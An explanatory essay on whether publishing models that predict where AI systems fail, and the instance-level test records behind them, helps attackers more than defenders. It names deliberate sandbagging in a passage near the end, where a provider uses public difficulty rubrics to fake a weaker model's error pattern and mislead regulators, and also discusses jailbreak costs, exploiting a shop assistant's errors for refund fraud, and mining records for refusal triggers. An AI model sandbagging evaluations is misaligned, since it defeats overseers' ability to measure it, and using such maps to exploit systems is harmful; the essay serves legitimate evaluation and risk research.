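# Dual-use risks of publishing models that predict where an AI system will fail

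## What is published and why it might help attackers

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely an AI system is to get a given input wrong, before the system runs on it. Researchers want such models because testing covers only a small fraction of the inputs a system will receive in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a developer may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs, while its users may send it billions. People can use a good predictor to decide where to test next and which requests to pass to a human. An attacker could also use it to find inputs that are likely to make the system fail.

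Dual-use material can help both attackers and defenders. Researchers now publish models that predict where an AI system will fail, as well as test records from which anyone can build such a model. The worry is that publication helps attackers more than defenders. That conclusion depends on several separate claims about attackers, defenders and the material, and it can be wrong even if most of them are true.

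### Three kinds of material

A hypothetical online shop has an AI assistant that handles messages about returns. (All figures for the shop are invented.) The assistant looks up the order, applies the shop's rules and approves or declines a refund. Each message is an instance, meaning one input given to an AI system in a test or in use.

A failure predictor for this assistant would read a new message and estimate the chance, say 30%, that the assistant will apply the wrong rule. One design, the assessor, learns from a system's past test results to predict its score on new instances. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the term and defined the assessor as a conditional probability, R̂(r | π, μ), the estimated probability of a result r given a system with profile π and a problem with features μ. In the shop, r is a right or wrong refund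 decision, π describes the assistant and μ describes the message. The paper proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. Work on failure prediction now also covers coding agents, which work through software problems over many steps, as in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026).

Instance-level results, which many sources call "item-level", list every test input with the system's response and its score. The shop's file might hold 5,000 test messages, each with the assistant's reply and a mark for right or wrong. An average over that file hides how accuracy varies across inputs. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

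Full records used to be rare. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results completely. In 2026, two projects began collecting these records in bulk. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, with the test items, test conditions and scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that covers 22,235 models. It holds mostly summary scores, but contributors can attach a file of prompts, outputs and scores, and for agents a full log of the tools used.

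A difficulty map describes how a system's chance of success varies with the kind of task and its difficulty. The shop's map might show that the assistant is right on 98% of simple returns and 60% of returns where the item was itself a replacement from an earlier exchange. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents a real example, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which scores tasks and models on the same set of abilities.

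Some of these categories can be derived from others. Anyone with the shop's file can train an assessor on it, or sort the messages by type and draw the map. A developer that keeps its predictor private but releases the complete file has therefore withheld very little. The map, however, contains only two percentages, so no one could reconstruct the 5,000 messages from it.

### Errors, exploits and the people involved

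Suppose an honest customer asks about returning a replacement kettle, and the assistant counts the return period from the wrong date. This is an ordinary error, a failure that nobody tried to cause. If a fraudster notices the same confusion and starts making exchanges to collect refunds long after the deadline, the fraudster has an exploit, which is a repeatable way of using a flaw to gain something the system's owner did not intend to allow.

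A safeguard is training, a filter or a rule meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For example, the shop's assistant might have a rule against disclosing other customers' addresses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as disclosing one of those addresses. The refund fraud needed no jailbreak because the assistant had no safeguard against it.

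The distinction between ordinary errors and jailbreaks matters because much of the published material is about the former, while people often fear the latter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates them, putting malfunctions and malicious use under different headings. Research on prediction does not separate them completely, though. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* includes a game in which a model must never reveal a password, a harmless stand-in for jailbreaking, so researchers already study forecasts of safeguard failures.

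Attackers range from a shopper trying to get a free kettle to a criminal gang or a state agency, and they vary widely in what they can do with a file of test results. Defenders include the developer that trains the system, the deployer that puts it to work (here, the shop), independent auditors and ordinary users. Only the developer and the deployer can change the system. An auditor can find and report a flaw, and a user can double-check the answer or go elsewhere.

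### The argument for withholding

The case against publication rests on five premises.

1. The material concerns failures that an attacker can use. A misread return deadline is worth money to somebody, and a wrong answer to a geometry puzzle usually isn't.
2. The material tells the attacker more than cheap probing would. Probing means sending a system inputs and watching what comes back.
3. The material holds for the system that the attacker actually faces, and not just for some earlier version or a different model.
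4. Attackers act on the material before defenders repair the flaw.
5. Defenders gain less from the material than attackers do.

If the published failures are useless to an attacker, easy to find without the publication, or absent from the live system, then publication does not help attackers and the argument fails. Comparing attackers' gains with defenders' matters only if attackers gain something. Each premise is also a matter of degree, and if all five held only weakly, the effect would be very small.

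The argument has force. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe an asymmetry in the search for software flaws, where an attacker needs only one flaw that works but a defender has to deal with all of them. Similarly, a difficulty map that is right about only one weak spot in ten is a poor guide to repair, but a fraudster can still profit from that one.

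A developer also cannot see someone train a predictor on a downloaded spreadsheet, whereas it can monitor traffic to its own service and block an account that keeps probing. This is an inference from how the services work, and no known study has measured how much it helps attackers.

The repositories only partly support the idea that the material fits the system under attack. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in *Every Eval Ever*, so the records cluster on widely used commercial products. But in 98% of the rows, the platform that served the model is missing or marked unknown. Because the same model can give different outputs on different platforms, as Batzner and colleagues note, an attacker would not know exactly which system such a row describes.

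### The argument for publishing

Attackers can already probe the shop's assistant, since anyone can open a chat and send messages until one makes it fail. Probing can be cheap even against safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 test by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, used a ready-made toolkit to look for jailbreaks that work across a whole field of misuse. Finding one cost about $58 on average for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the test found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A predictor would save an attacker little where a jailbreak costs $58. A reliable hint about where to look would be worth far more against the two models for which the test found no jailbreak, if a predictor of ordinary errors could supply one.

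Many defenders are worse placed than attackers to do their own testing. Burnell and colleagues observe that outside groups such as algorithmic justice organisations often lack the resources and expertise to evaluate systems in detail, and that detailed results would spare them some of this work. They also expect such results to help developers pinpoint weaknesses before a serious failure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that ordinary users could check whether a system handles cases like theirs before relying on it.

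Publishing evaluation results saves auditors and researchers more money than it saves attackers. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the evaluations already in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An attacker looking for one weakness in one system has no reason to rerun all of them. The people who need results that broad are mostly auditors and researchers who want to compare many systems over many tasks.

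Secrecy also removes a reason to fix flaws. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, argued in the context of computer security that disclosing a flaw can prompt its repair. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two researchers in AI governance, discuss his work in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Burnell and colleagues report that many AI researchers hold back their results partly for fear that others will find flaws or biases in their systems. Publicity clearly matters to researchers, then, though embarrassment may not lead them to fix the flaws.

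The item-level paper supports publication and answers the objections that test questions will leak into training data and that releases make extra work. It does not answer the objection that attackers could misuse what is published. It proposes delayed release and restricted access, but mainly to protect the tests, privacy and licences.

### More help than what?

The marginal effect of publication is what it adds to what attackers and defenders could do without it. Publication does net damage when the harm that attackers cause only because of it is greater than the harm that defenders prevent only because of it.

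Whether publishing a difficulty map increases fraud depends on what would happen without publication. Suppose that without publication a fraudster would find the shop's exchange flaw on day 7 and the shop would repair it on day 365, which gives 358 days of fraud. A published map lets the fraudster exploit the flaw on day 1, but complaints from auditors and customers force a repair on day 30. The fraudster starts earlier, as advocates of withholding would expect, but the fraud lasts 29 days instead of 358. Now suppose the shop had the same map in private and would finish its repair on day 10 whether or not the map was published. Publication would then lengthen the fraud from three days to nine.

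Instead of publishing a predictive model immediately or withholding it, a researcher could share it only with the AI system's operator or follow coordinated disclosure, the software practice of telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. If the operator would have made the same repair after private sharing, that repair is not an advantage of publication over private sharing.

Kapoor and colleagues made this kind of comparison central to the debate over open foundation models, AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download. In their example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this proves little about added risk if the same information is already on the internet. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the attackers, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders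 could respond, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these six steps and found that six were incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. The six steps also cover only risk, and Kapoor and colleagues offer no method for weighing added benefits against added risks.

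According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry divide evidence about misuse into plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use in the world. The argument that published failure predictors help attackers is at the plausibility stage. No known study measures how much releasing one changes the number or cost of attacks.

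Shevlane and Dafoe give the fullest account of what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, for instance by discovering it themselves, and whether attackers could absorb and apply it. Publication matters most for attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to reach it alone. A shopper who cannot run a predictor is below this zone, and a gang that has already probed the assistant for a month is above it.

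They ask the same questions about defenders' prior knowledge and skill. They also ask whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether an adequate solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

By these tests, disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can usually write a patch and send it to customers, and attackers may well have found the flaw already. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this, but they object that the AI community adopted the same conclusion when it borrowed the vocabulary of computer security. Some AI research makes it easier to exploit people and institutions, for example by imitating a voice that a listener trusts, and nobody can patch that trust the way a vendor patches software. They conclude that AI researchers cannot assume that openness favours defence, and should look at how other fields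 handle dangerous knowledge as well as at computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, but a known weakness in a deployed system is a narrower case. By their tests, it lies somewhere between a software bug and a faked voice. The shop could start sending every exchange case to a human this evening, and the change would cover all its customers at once. But if the weakness is in how the underlying model reads dates, only the developer can remove it, and until then every other shop that uses the model has the same problem.

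## How failure predictors work and how accurate they are

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined the assessor broadly enough to cover different systems and kinds of result. A common, simpler version covers one system and two results, right and wrong. It is a function a(x) that takes a description x of an input and returns the estimated probability that the system will succeed. The estimated probability of failure is 1 − a(x).

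### Training an assessor

Training starts from instance-level results, such as the shop's file of 5,000 marked messages. The builder turns each message into a list of numbers, called features. These could be simple, such as the message's length and a 1 or 0 for whether it mentions a replacement item. They could also come from an embedding, a method that converts text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The features don't include the assistant's reply, because the assessor has to make its prediction before the assistant replies.

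The builder then sets aside some of the messages, say 1,000, and fits a statistical model to the other 4,000, adjusting it until its probabilities match the marks as closely as possible. Next, the builder tests the model by comparing its predictions for the 1,000 remaining messages with their marks. If the predictions are accurate enough, the shop can score each new message before the assistant handles it.

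*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing assessors, which predict where a system will fail. An assessor may not use the system's output, so the system need not be run on inputs it will probably fail, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead the assessor. Assessors may use internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes the input, but only the developer of a closed commercial model has access to those. The benchmark's baseline assessors need only the text of the inputs and the system's marks on them.

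### Ranking and calibration

A predictor's accuracy can mean how well it ranks inputs by risk or how closely its percentages match how often the assistant actually fails. AUROC measures the ranking. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen message the assistant got wrong than to a randomly chosen message it got right, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is about the percentages. If a predictor gives a 70% chance of success to many messages, the assistant should succeed on about 70% of them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

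ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of inputs in bin b, N is the total number of inputs, p_b is the average prediction in the bin, and s_b is the share of the bin's inputs on which the system succeeded. The best possible value is zero.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant is right on 80% of messages. A predictor that answers "80%" every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every message the same score. Another predictor gives 65% to every message the assistant gets right and 60% to every message it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but its predictions average 64%, well below the assistant's actual accuracy. A fraudster or a tester looking for failures could still use the second predictor by starting with the messages it scores lowest. A shop that wants to know how many errors to expect also needs calibration.

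Predicting failures from the text alone is hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 baseline assessors for each of 41 language models, combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. They trained and tested the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with questions in many subjects. Most of the 492 assessors did about as well as guessing, and only a few were clearly better, with an AUROC near 0.7. Their paper also cites an experiment in which people predicting GPT-4's performance barely beat random guessing.

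### Describing what a task demands

ADeLe does considerably better. It describes an input by what answering it requires, whereas most assessors rely on features of the wording. The method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026.

Eleven of the 18 demand scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need for the task, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

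Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". The researchers tied the levels to the human population. For a level 3 question, a group needs about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one of them will answer correctly, and each further level needs a group ten times as large.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 instances on 18 scales because the 289,944 ratings were too many to produce by hand. For each scale, it received a written rubric with examples of every level, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each instance, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

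### From demands to a difficulty map

A model's ability on one scale is the demand level at which its success rate falls to 50%. To find it, the researchers keep only the instances where no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They work out the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which has the standard form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where d is the demand, θ is the ability and s sets how steep the curve is. When d equals θ, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

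Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It should get about half of the questions at that level right, with more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. Its average accuracy on the same set of questions was 62%, but that average depends on how many of the questions are hard. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, accuracy would drop below 40% while the ability stayed at 4.3.

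The 18 abilities and their curves form a difficulty map of the model. These maps show, for instance, that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length do better at logic and at picking out relevant information. Some curves are steep, so the demand level is a good guide to success. Others are much flatter, such as the one for social science knowledge, where the level is a poor guide to whether a model will get a particular question right.

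In the preprint's small example of how to use a map, a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting each demand from the matching ability gives +1, −2, +3 and +2. The second ability is two levels short, so the prediction is failure, and the shortfall explains why. The three spare levels on the third ability don't help, because the task requires little of it. If the curve for the second ability had a steepness of 1, the formula would put the chance of success on that demand at 1 / (1 + e²), about 12%. One could also ask what would change the result, such as a system with a second ability of 5 or an easier version of the task.

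A map of an AI system's weaknesses is a coarse guide for both testers and attackers. A fraudster who learned that a shop's assistant is weak at logical reasoning above level 3 would still have to find a refund request that requires reasoning that difficult and would make money if the assistant got it wrong.

### How accurate the predictions are

To make predictions, the researchers train a random forest on the 19 numbers. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees into a probability. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the logical demand above 3?" Training the forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. Running a large language model on the whole test set can take hundreds or thousands of hours on specialised chips, so nearly all of the computing goes into producing the test results.

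On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), the researchers invite others to use their rubrics and rated questions and to send in instance-level results, including prompts and responses. An outsider who trained a random forest on such results would still need to rate each new input on the 18 scales before scoring it.

The study covered 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. The researchers tested the forest on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. They compared it with a random forest trained on word embeddings and with a small Llama model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the text. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate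 models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the demand-based assessor misorders one in four pairs of a success and a failure. Its predicted probabilities are still fairly accurate, differing from the observed rates by about four percentage points on average. The word-embedding assessor fails on unseen benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so a person using it to look for failures would have found fewer than by picking questions at random.

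The 0.84 may somewhat overstate how well ADeLe predicts failure. Assessors based on embeddings reach 0.81 in this study, but the best of them reached only about 0.7 in *PredictaBoard*. The comparison is loose because the models and classifiers differ. One likely reason for the gap is that ADeLe's questions range from simple date arithmetic to mathematics olympiad problems, and a predictor can score well just by telling these apart. *PredictaBoard* trained and tested its assessors on one benchmark, which is harder. The shop's assistant does only one job, so finding its bad refund decisions among thousands of similar ones is probably closer to the *PredictaBoard* test.

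### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar material

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* attributes most of the drop in accuracy on new material to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks often cover different combinations of demands. For example, if the researchers leave out the chemistry benchmark, the random forest has few similar cases to learn from. They expect that a more varied set of questions would make accuracy on new material match accuracy on familiar tasks, but this is a hypothesis.

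The other gap is a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often, so there were few clear failures to learn from. Predictions for the reasoning models worsened most. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.81 on unseen tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

More data won't remove all of the uncertainty in predicting failures. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly or remember a question from its training. Reasoning models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and small changes in wording can make a right answer wrong.

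The 0.75 figure for unseen benchmarks is the most relevant of the three to what an attacker could do, because a fraudulent refund request looks nothing like an exam question. Even that may be too high an estimate for attacks, because the unseen benchmarks still had clear questions and agreed answers.

### Newer models

All of these figures come from old models. The most recent OpenAI model in the study is a version of o1 from December 2024, and the *Nature* version uses the same 15 models. Microsoft's summary of the *Nature* paper describes GPT-5 as an improvement on standard models in areas such as logic and mathematics, but gives no prediction accuracy for it.

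The summary also says that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint reports AUROC, which isn't the share of correct predictions. Its closest figure is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar rather than new tasks.

Stronger models would probably be harder to predict with the same questions. o1 answered 84% of them correctly, which left about 2,500 failures to learn from. A model that answered 95% correctly would leave about 800. The researchers plan to add harder questions and extend the scales beyond level 5, which should help. The accuracy of such an assessor for current models is an open question.

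Some later work adds a different kind of information. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure propensities, meaning a model's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks. More ability is always better, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. They therefore replace the single S-curve with a hill:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

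Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The number a sets the steepness, and A scales the peak of the hill to 1. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

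Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards either extreme of four tendencies, and found that a model's abilities and tendencies together predicted its results better than either did alone. This could matter for misuse, because a safeguard depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. However, the tendencies they tested were fairly harmless, and none is a safeguard: colour preference, attitude to risk, extraversion and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge.

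### Weaker systems can be easier to predict

A system that fails more often can be the safer one to use if its failures follow a pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with two invented systems. System A is right 66% of the time and System B only 50%, but B's assessor is much better at predicting when its system will succeed. They compare the assessors by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better. A's assessor scores 0.132 and B's scores 0.029, so B's users know much better when to rely on their system.

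In ADeLe's results on unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o was less accurate overall than o1 (71% against 84%) but more predictable, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.71. Part of the gap in predictability may come from the shortage of questions hard enough for o1.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Its example is six hypothetical self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One struggles on winding roads and another in fog, while two others fail in no pattern that a simple formula could capture. The first car's owner can keep it off mountain roads, but the owners of the last two have little basis for deciding which trips to avoid.

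The shop can't choose what customers write, but if the assistant's errors follow a pattern, the shop can use it to decide which messages to send to the assistant. The fraudster can use the same pattern to decide what to write. If the errors are random, both can only guess. Making systems more predictable is therefore dual-use, even if nobody publishes a predictor. This is an inference from how the predictors work, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

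### What defenders can do with a predictor

An operator with a good assessor can reject a risky input, pass it to a more reliable system or ask a person to check the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as a layer of protection alongside output filters and the model's own safeguards. Developers could also use an assessor during training to flag inputs where feedback on the model's answers is likely to be wrong.

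*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a team that uses language models to clean up data and predicts where they will make ordinary errors. The team wants to send each job to the cheapest model that will get it right, and to hold back jobs that no model is likely to get right. In another of the paper's examples, a company predicts safeguard failures. It blocks prompts that it expects will lead its model to produce content that breaks the company's safety policies.

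How useful a failure predictor is depends on how many errors the operator can accept. Say a shop receives 1,000 messages a day and tolerates errors on 10% of those it leaves to its AI assistant. It sorts the messages from safest to riskiest and assigns them to the assistant in that order until it expects the error rate to reach 10%. If that happens after 600 messages, staff handle the other 400. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the 60% that the assistant keeps the "predictably valid region", and they use its size to compare different pairings of an AI system with an assessor, their term for a failure predictor.

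The baseline assessors could pick out a reasonably large set of questions on which the models made errors at most 20% of the time. When the limit was 10%, the set was drastically smaller, and below 5% it was close to empty for every assessor.

Current predictors therefore seem better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A rough ranking can save time for someone who needs to find only some failures, such as an attacker, while a business that wants very few errors needs a predictor that misses almost none. This gives some support to the argument for withholding predictors, but testers are also looking for failures and benefit in the same way.

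### Misuse that the researchers foresee

Pacchiardi and colleagues' main worry is that "bad actors" could exploit a system if they can predict which inputs will cause harm. They think the net effect is probably still positive, because safety researchers could fix the weaknesses before deployment. They don't measure this effect, and their reasoning only covers unreleased systems. The models in both *PredictaBoard* and ADeLe were already in public use when the researchers published their results, so attackers could have used the findings immediately.

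Attackers also face a practical limit, because an assessor scores existing inputs and doesn't produce new ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that future competitions could consider whether people can run an assessor in reverse, to generate inputs on which a model will reach a chosen score. They say this could help with red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A method that generated low-scoring inputs would be much more useful to an attacker than a ranking of existing ones.

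*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a different misuse, in identical words in the preprint and the supplement to the *Nature* version. A dishonest provider could use the public scales for sandbagging, which means making its model do badly on a test on purpose. A model that fails at random, or that fails easy questions and passes hard ones, looks suspicious. With the rubrics, the provider could choose which questions to get wrong so that the model's errors resemble those of a weaker model. A regulator might then underestimate what the model can do.

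In this case the attacker is the company that owns the model, and it needs the rubrics rather than anyone's test results. Keeping a trained predictor or a results file private wouldn't stop it. Keeping the rubrics private might, but then outsiders couldn't check the ratings or apply the scales to their own tasks. The researchers also note that a developer could use the same method honestly, to limit a model by making it refuse questions above a certain level of demand. They suggest this could work better than trying to make a model forget what it has learned.

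Pacchiardi and colleagues also worry that people may over-rely on a system that has become safer, treating it as if it were completely safe. They want designers to take this into account and users to learn about it, and they judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. In the shop, staff might stop reading any message that the assessor rates at 95% or above. Even with perfect calibration, the assistant could get up to 50 in every 1,000 of those messages wrong. If the shop uses a published assessor, a fraudster could also run it on his own messages and send only the ones that staff won't read.

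## What released instance-level results reveal

The instance-level records in OpenEval (April 2026) and Every Eval Ever (June 2026) hold much more than whether an answer was right.

### What a record contains

OpenEval holds more than 160,000 test questions, or items, with responses from 11 to 252 models in each dataset. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, each item's entry lists the benchmark, its version, the question and the reference answers, followed by the models' responses. Each response includes one or more scores, the model's settings and the exact input the model received, which may differ from the original question because testers often add instructions.

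Every Eval Ever has similar records. These are the main fields that Batzner and colleagues define for a single test input, with invented entries for the shop:

| Field | What it holds | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The test, the run, the model and the item | Returns test, run 12, model B, message 4 |
| Hash | A code computed from the question and its correct answer | A long string of characters |
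| Input | The question, the correct answer and any options | The customer's message and the right decision |
| Output or messages | The answer or, for agents, a transcript with every tool call | The reply and the order lookup |
| Answer extraction | Where in the output the final answer appears | The line that approves the refund |
| Evaluation | The score, and whether the answer is correct | Wrong |
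| Usage and timing | The amount of text processed and the response time | 212 words, 1.4 seconds |
| Error | Refusals, timeouts and technical faults | None |
| Metadata | Subject, difficulty or tags | "Exchanges" |

An assessor needs only the input and the score. Judging by their contents, some of the other fields could help an attacker directly. The error field can record a refusal, so results from an ordinary test may show which requests trigger a model's safeguards. An agent's transcript shows what the agent did just before a mistake.

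Deleting the questions from a release wouldn't necessarily protect them. Anyone who has the benchmark can compute the same hashes and match each score to its question. Burnell and colleagues, arguing for openness, similarly point out that researchers who can get the test can extract the items' features themselves, even if the release includes none.

Every Eval Ever holds mostly summary scores, partly because about 71% of its evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers usually print only averages. The data are also ageing. GPT-4o has by far the most runs, and the newest of the 25 most tested models is GPT-5, from August 2025.

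Released results are hard to take back. Batzner and colleagues' rules allow a contributor to have a faulty record marked as retracted, but the record stays in the repository so that earlier analyses remain reproducible.

### From marks to predictions

Suppose the shop tests four models, A to D, on five messages and publishes the marks, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The models' averages are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. An outsider can't work out from these averages which messages the models tend to get wrong, but can see it in the full table. Anyone can compute the table's last three columns from the marks alone.

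| Message | A | B | C | D | Share right (p) | Discrimination (r) | Fitted difficulty (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unopened kettle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | −1.57 |
| 2. Damaged lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | −1.57 |
| 3. Gift without a receipt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 4. Replacement item | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 5. Sale item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.88 | 1.57 |

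The simplest measure of difficulty is p, the share of models that got the item right. A higher p means an easier item.

Discrimination, r, is the correlation between the models' marks on one item and their total scores on all the others. It shows whether stronger models do better on the item. A and B got message 3 right. The models scored 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the other four messages, so the stronger ones tended to get message 3 right too, and r is 0.71. Only D, the weakest model, got message 5 right, so r for message 5 is −0.88. A value near or below zero suggests a problem with the item. Perhaps the staff marked message 5 by last year's rules.

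The last column comes from a one-parameter item response model, which describes each item by a single number, its difficulty:

P(model j gets item i right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. This is the same S-curve that ADeLe uses, with the steepness fixed at 1. Software fits it by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed marks most probable. Only the gaps between these numbers affect the predicted chances, so the difficulties in the table are set to average zero. The fitted abilities are 1.94 for A, 0.61 for B, −0.61 for C and −1.94 for D. The formula gives A a 59% chance of getting message 4 right and B a 28% chance.

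The formula also works for a model that isn't in the table. A tester could send a fifth model a few of the messages to estimate its ability. If the estimate were 0, the formula would give the model a 17% chance on message 4, and the tester wouldn't have to send that message.

The example also shows how the method can go wrong. Messages 4 and 5 get the same difficulty because one model was right about each, even though their patterns are opposite. Checking r first would catch this. But five messages are still too few, because correcting the marks on message 5 would leave A with every answer right and D with every answer wrong, and the formula gives no finite ability for either.

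Real releases are large enough to fit this model. Batzner and colleagues fitted it to three datasets in their repository, each with 63 to 350 items and 46 to 69 AI models. They used an existing software package and only the field that records whether an answer is correct. The puzzles in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing test, were harder and more varied than the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

The fitted difficulties cover only the items in the file. To score a new message, an attacker or tester still needs an assessor, which anyone can train on the same file.

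An attacker might not bother with a predictive model, because the rows marked wrong already list known failures. In the shop's file, each of these rows is a refund request that the assistant mishandled, while in a public benchmark most are exam questions.

### What defenders have found

Instance-level results have helped researchers find faults in tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* uses the results of 66 models on 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. For each item, it reports the correlation between getting that item right and doing well on the rest of the test. One item had a correlation of 0.84, while others were close to zero or negative. The 144 hardest items, which fewer than one in five models got right, averaged −0.02, or almost no correlation.

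MMLU-Pro, a revised version that experts reviewed, still had some such items, but a smaller share. A low r can mean that an item's wording is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, but it can also mean that the item tests a skill the rest of the benchmark barely covers. Somebody has to read the item to find out. Until then, an attacker or tester who treats the hardest-looking items as a list of weaknesses may be targeting errors in the test.

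The same paper found that Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, partly measures which animals a model tends to name, although it is meant to measure deduction. In one item, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so the correct answer is that Emily is afraid of mice. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail together, and then sorted the items into three groups. The animal in the answer shouldn't matter if the task measures only deduction, but all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. A model that tends to answer "wolf" would do well on the wolf items even if it couldn't reason.

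Burnell and colleagues describe a similar case in computer vision, where a system that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the picture's source.

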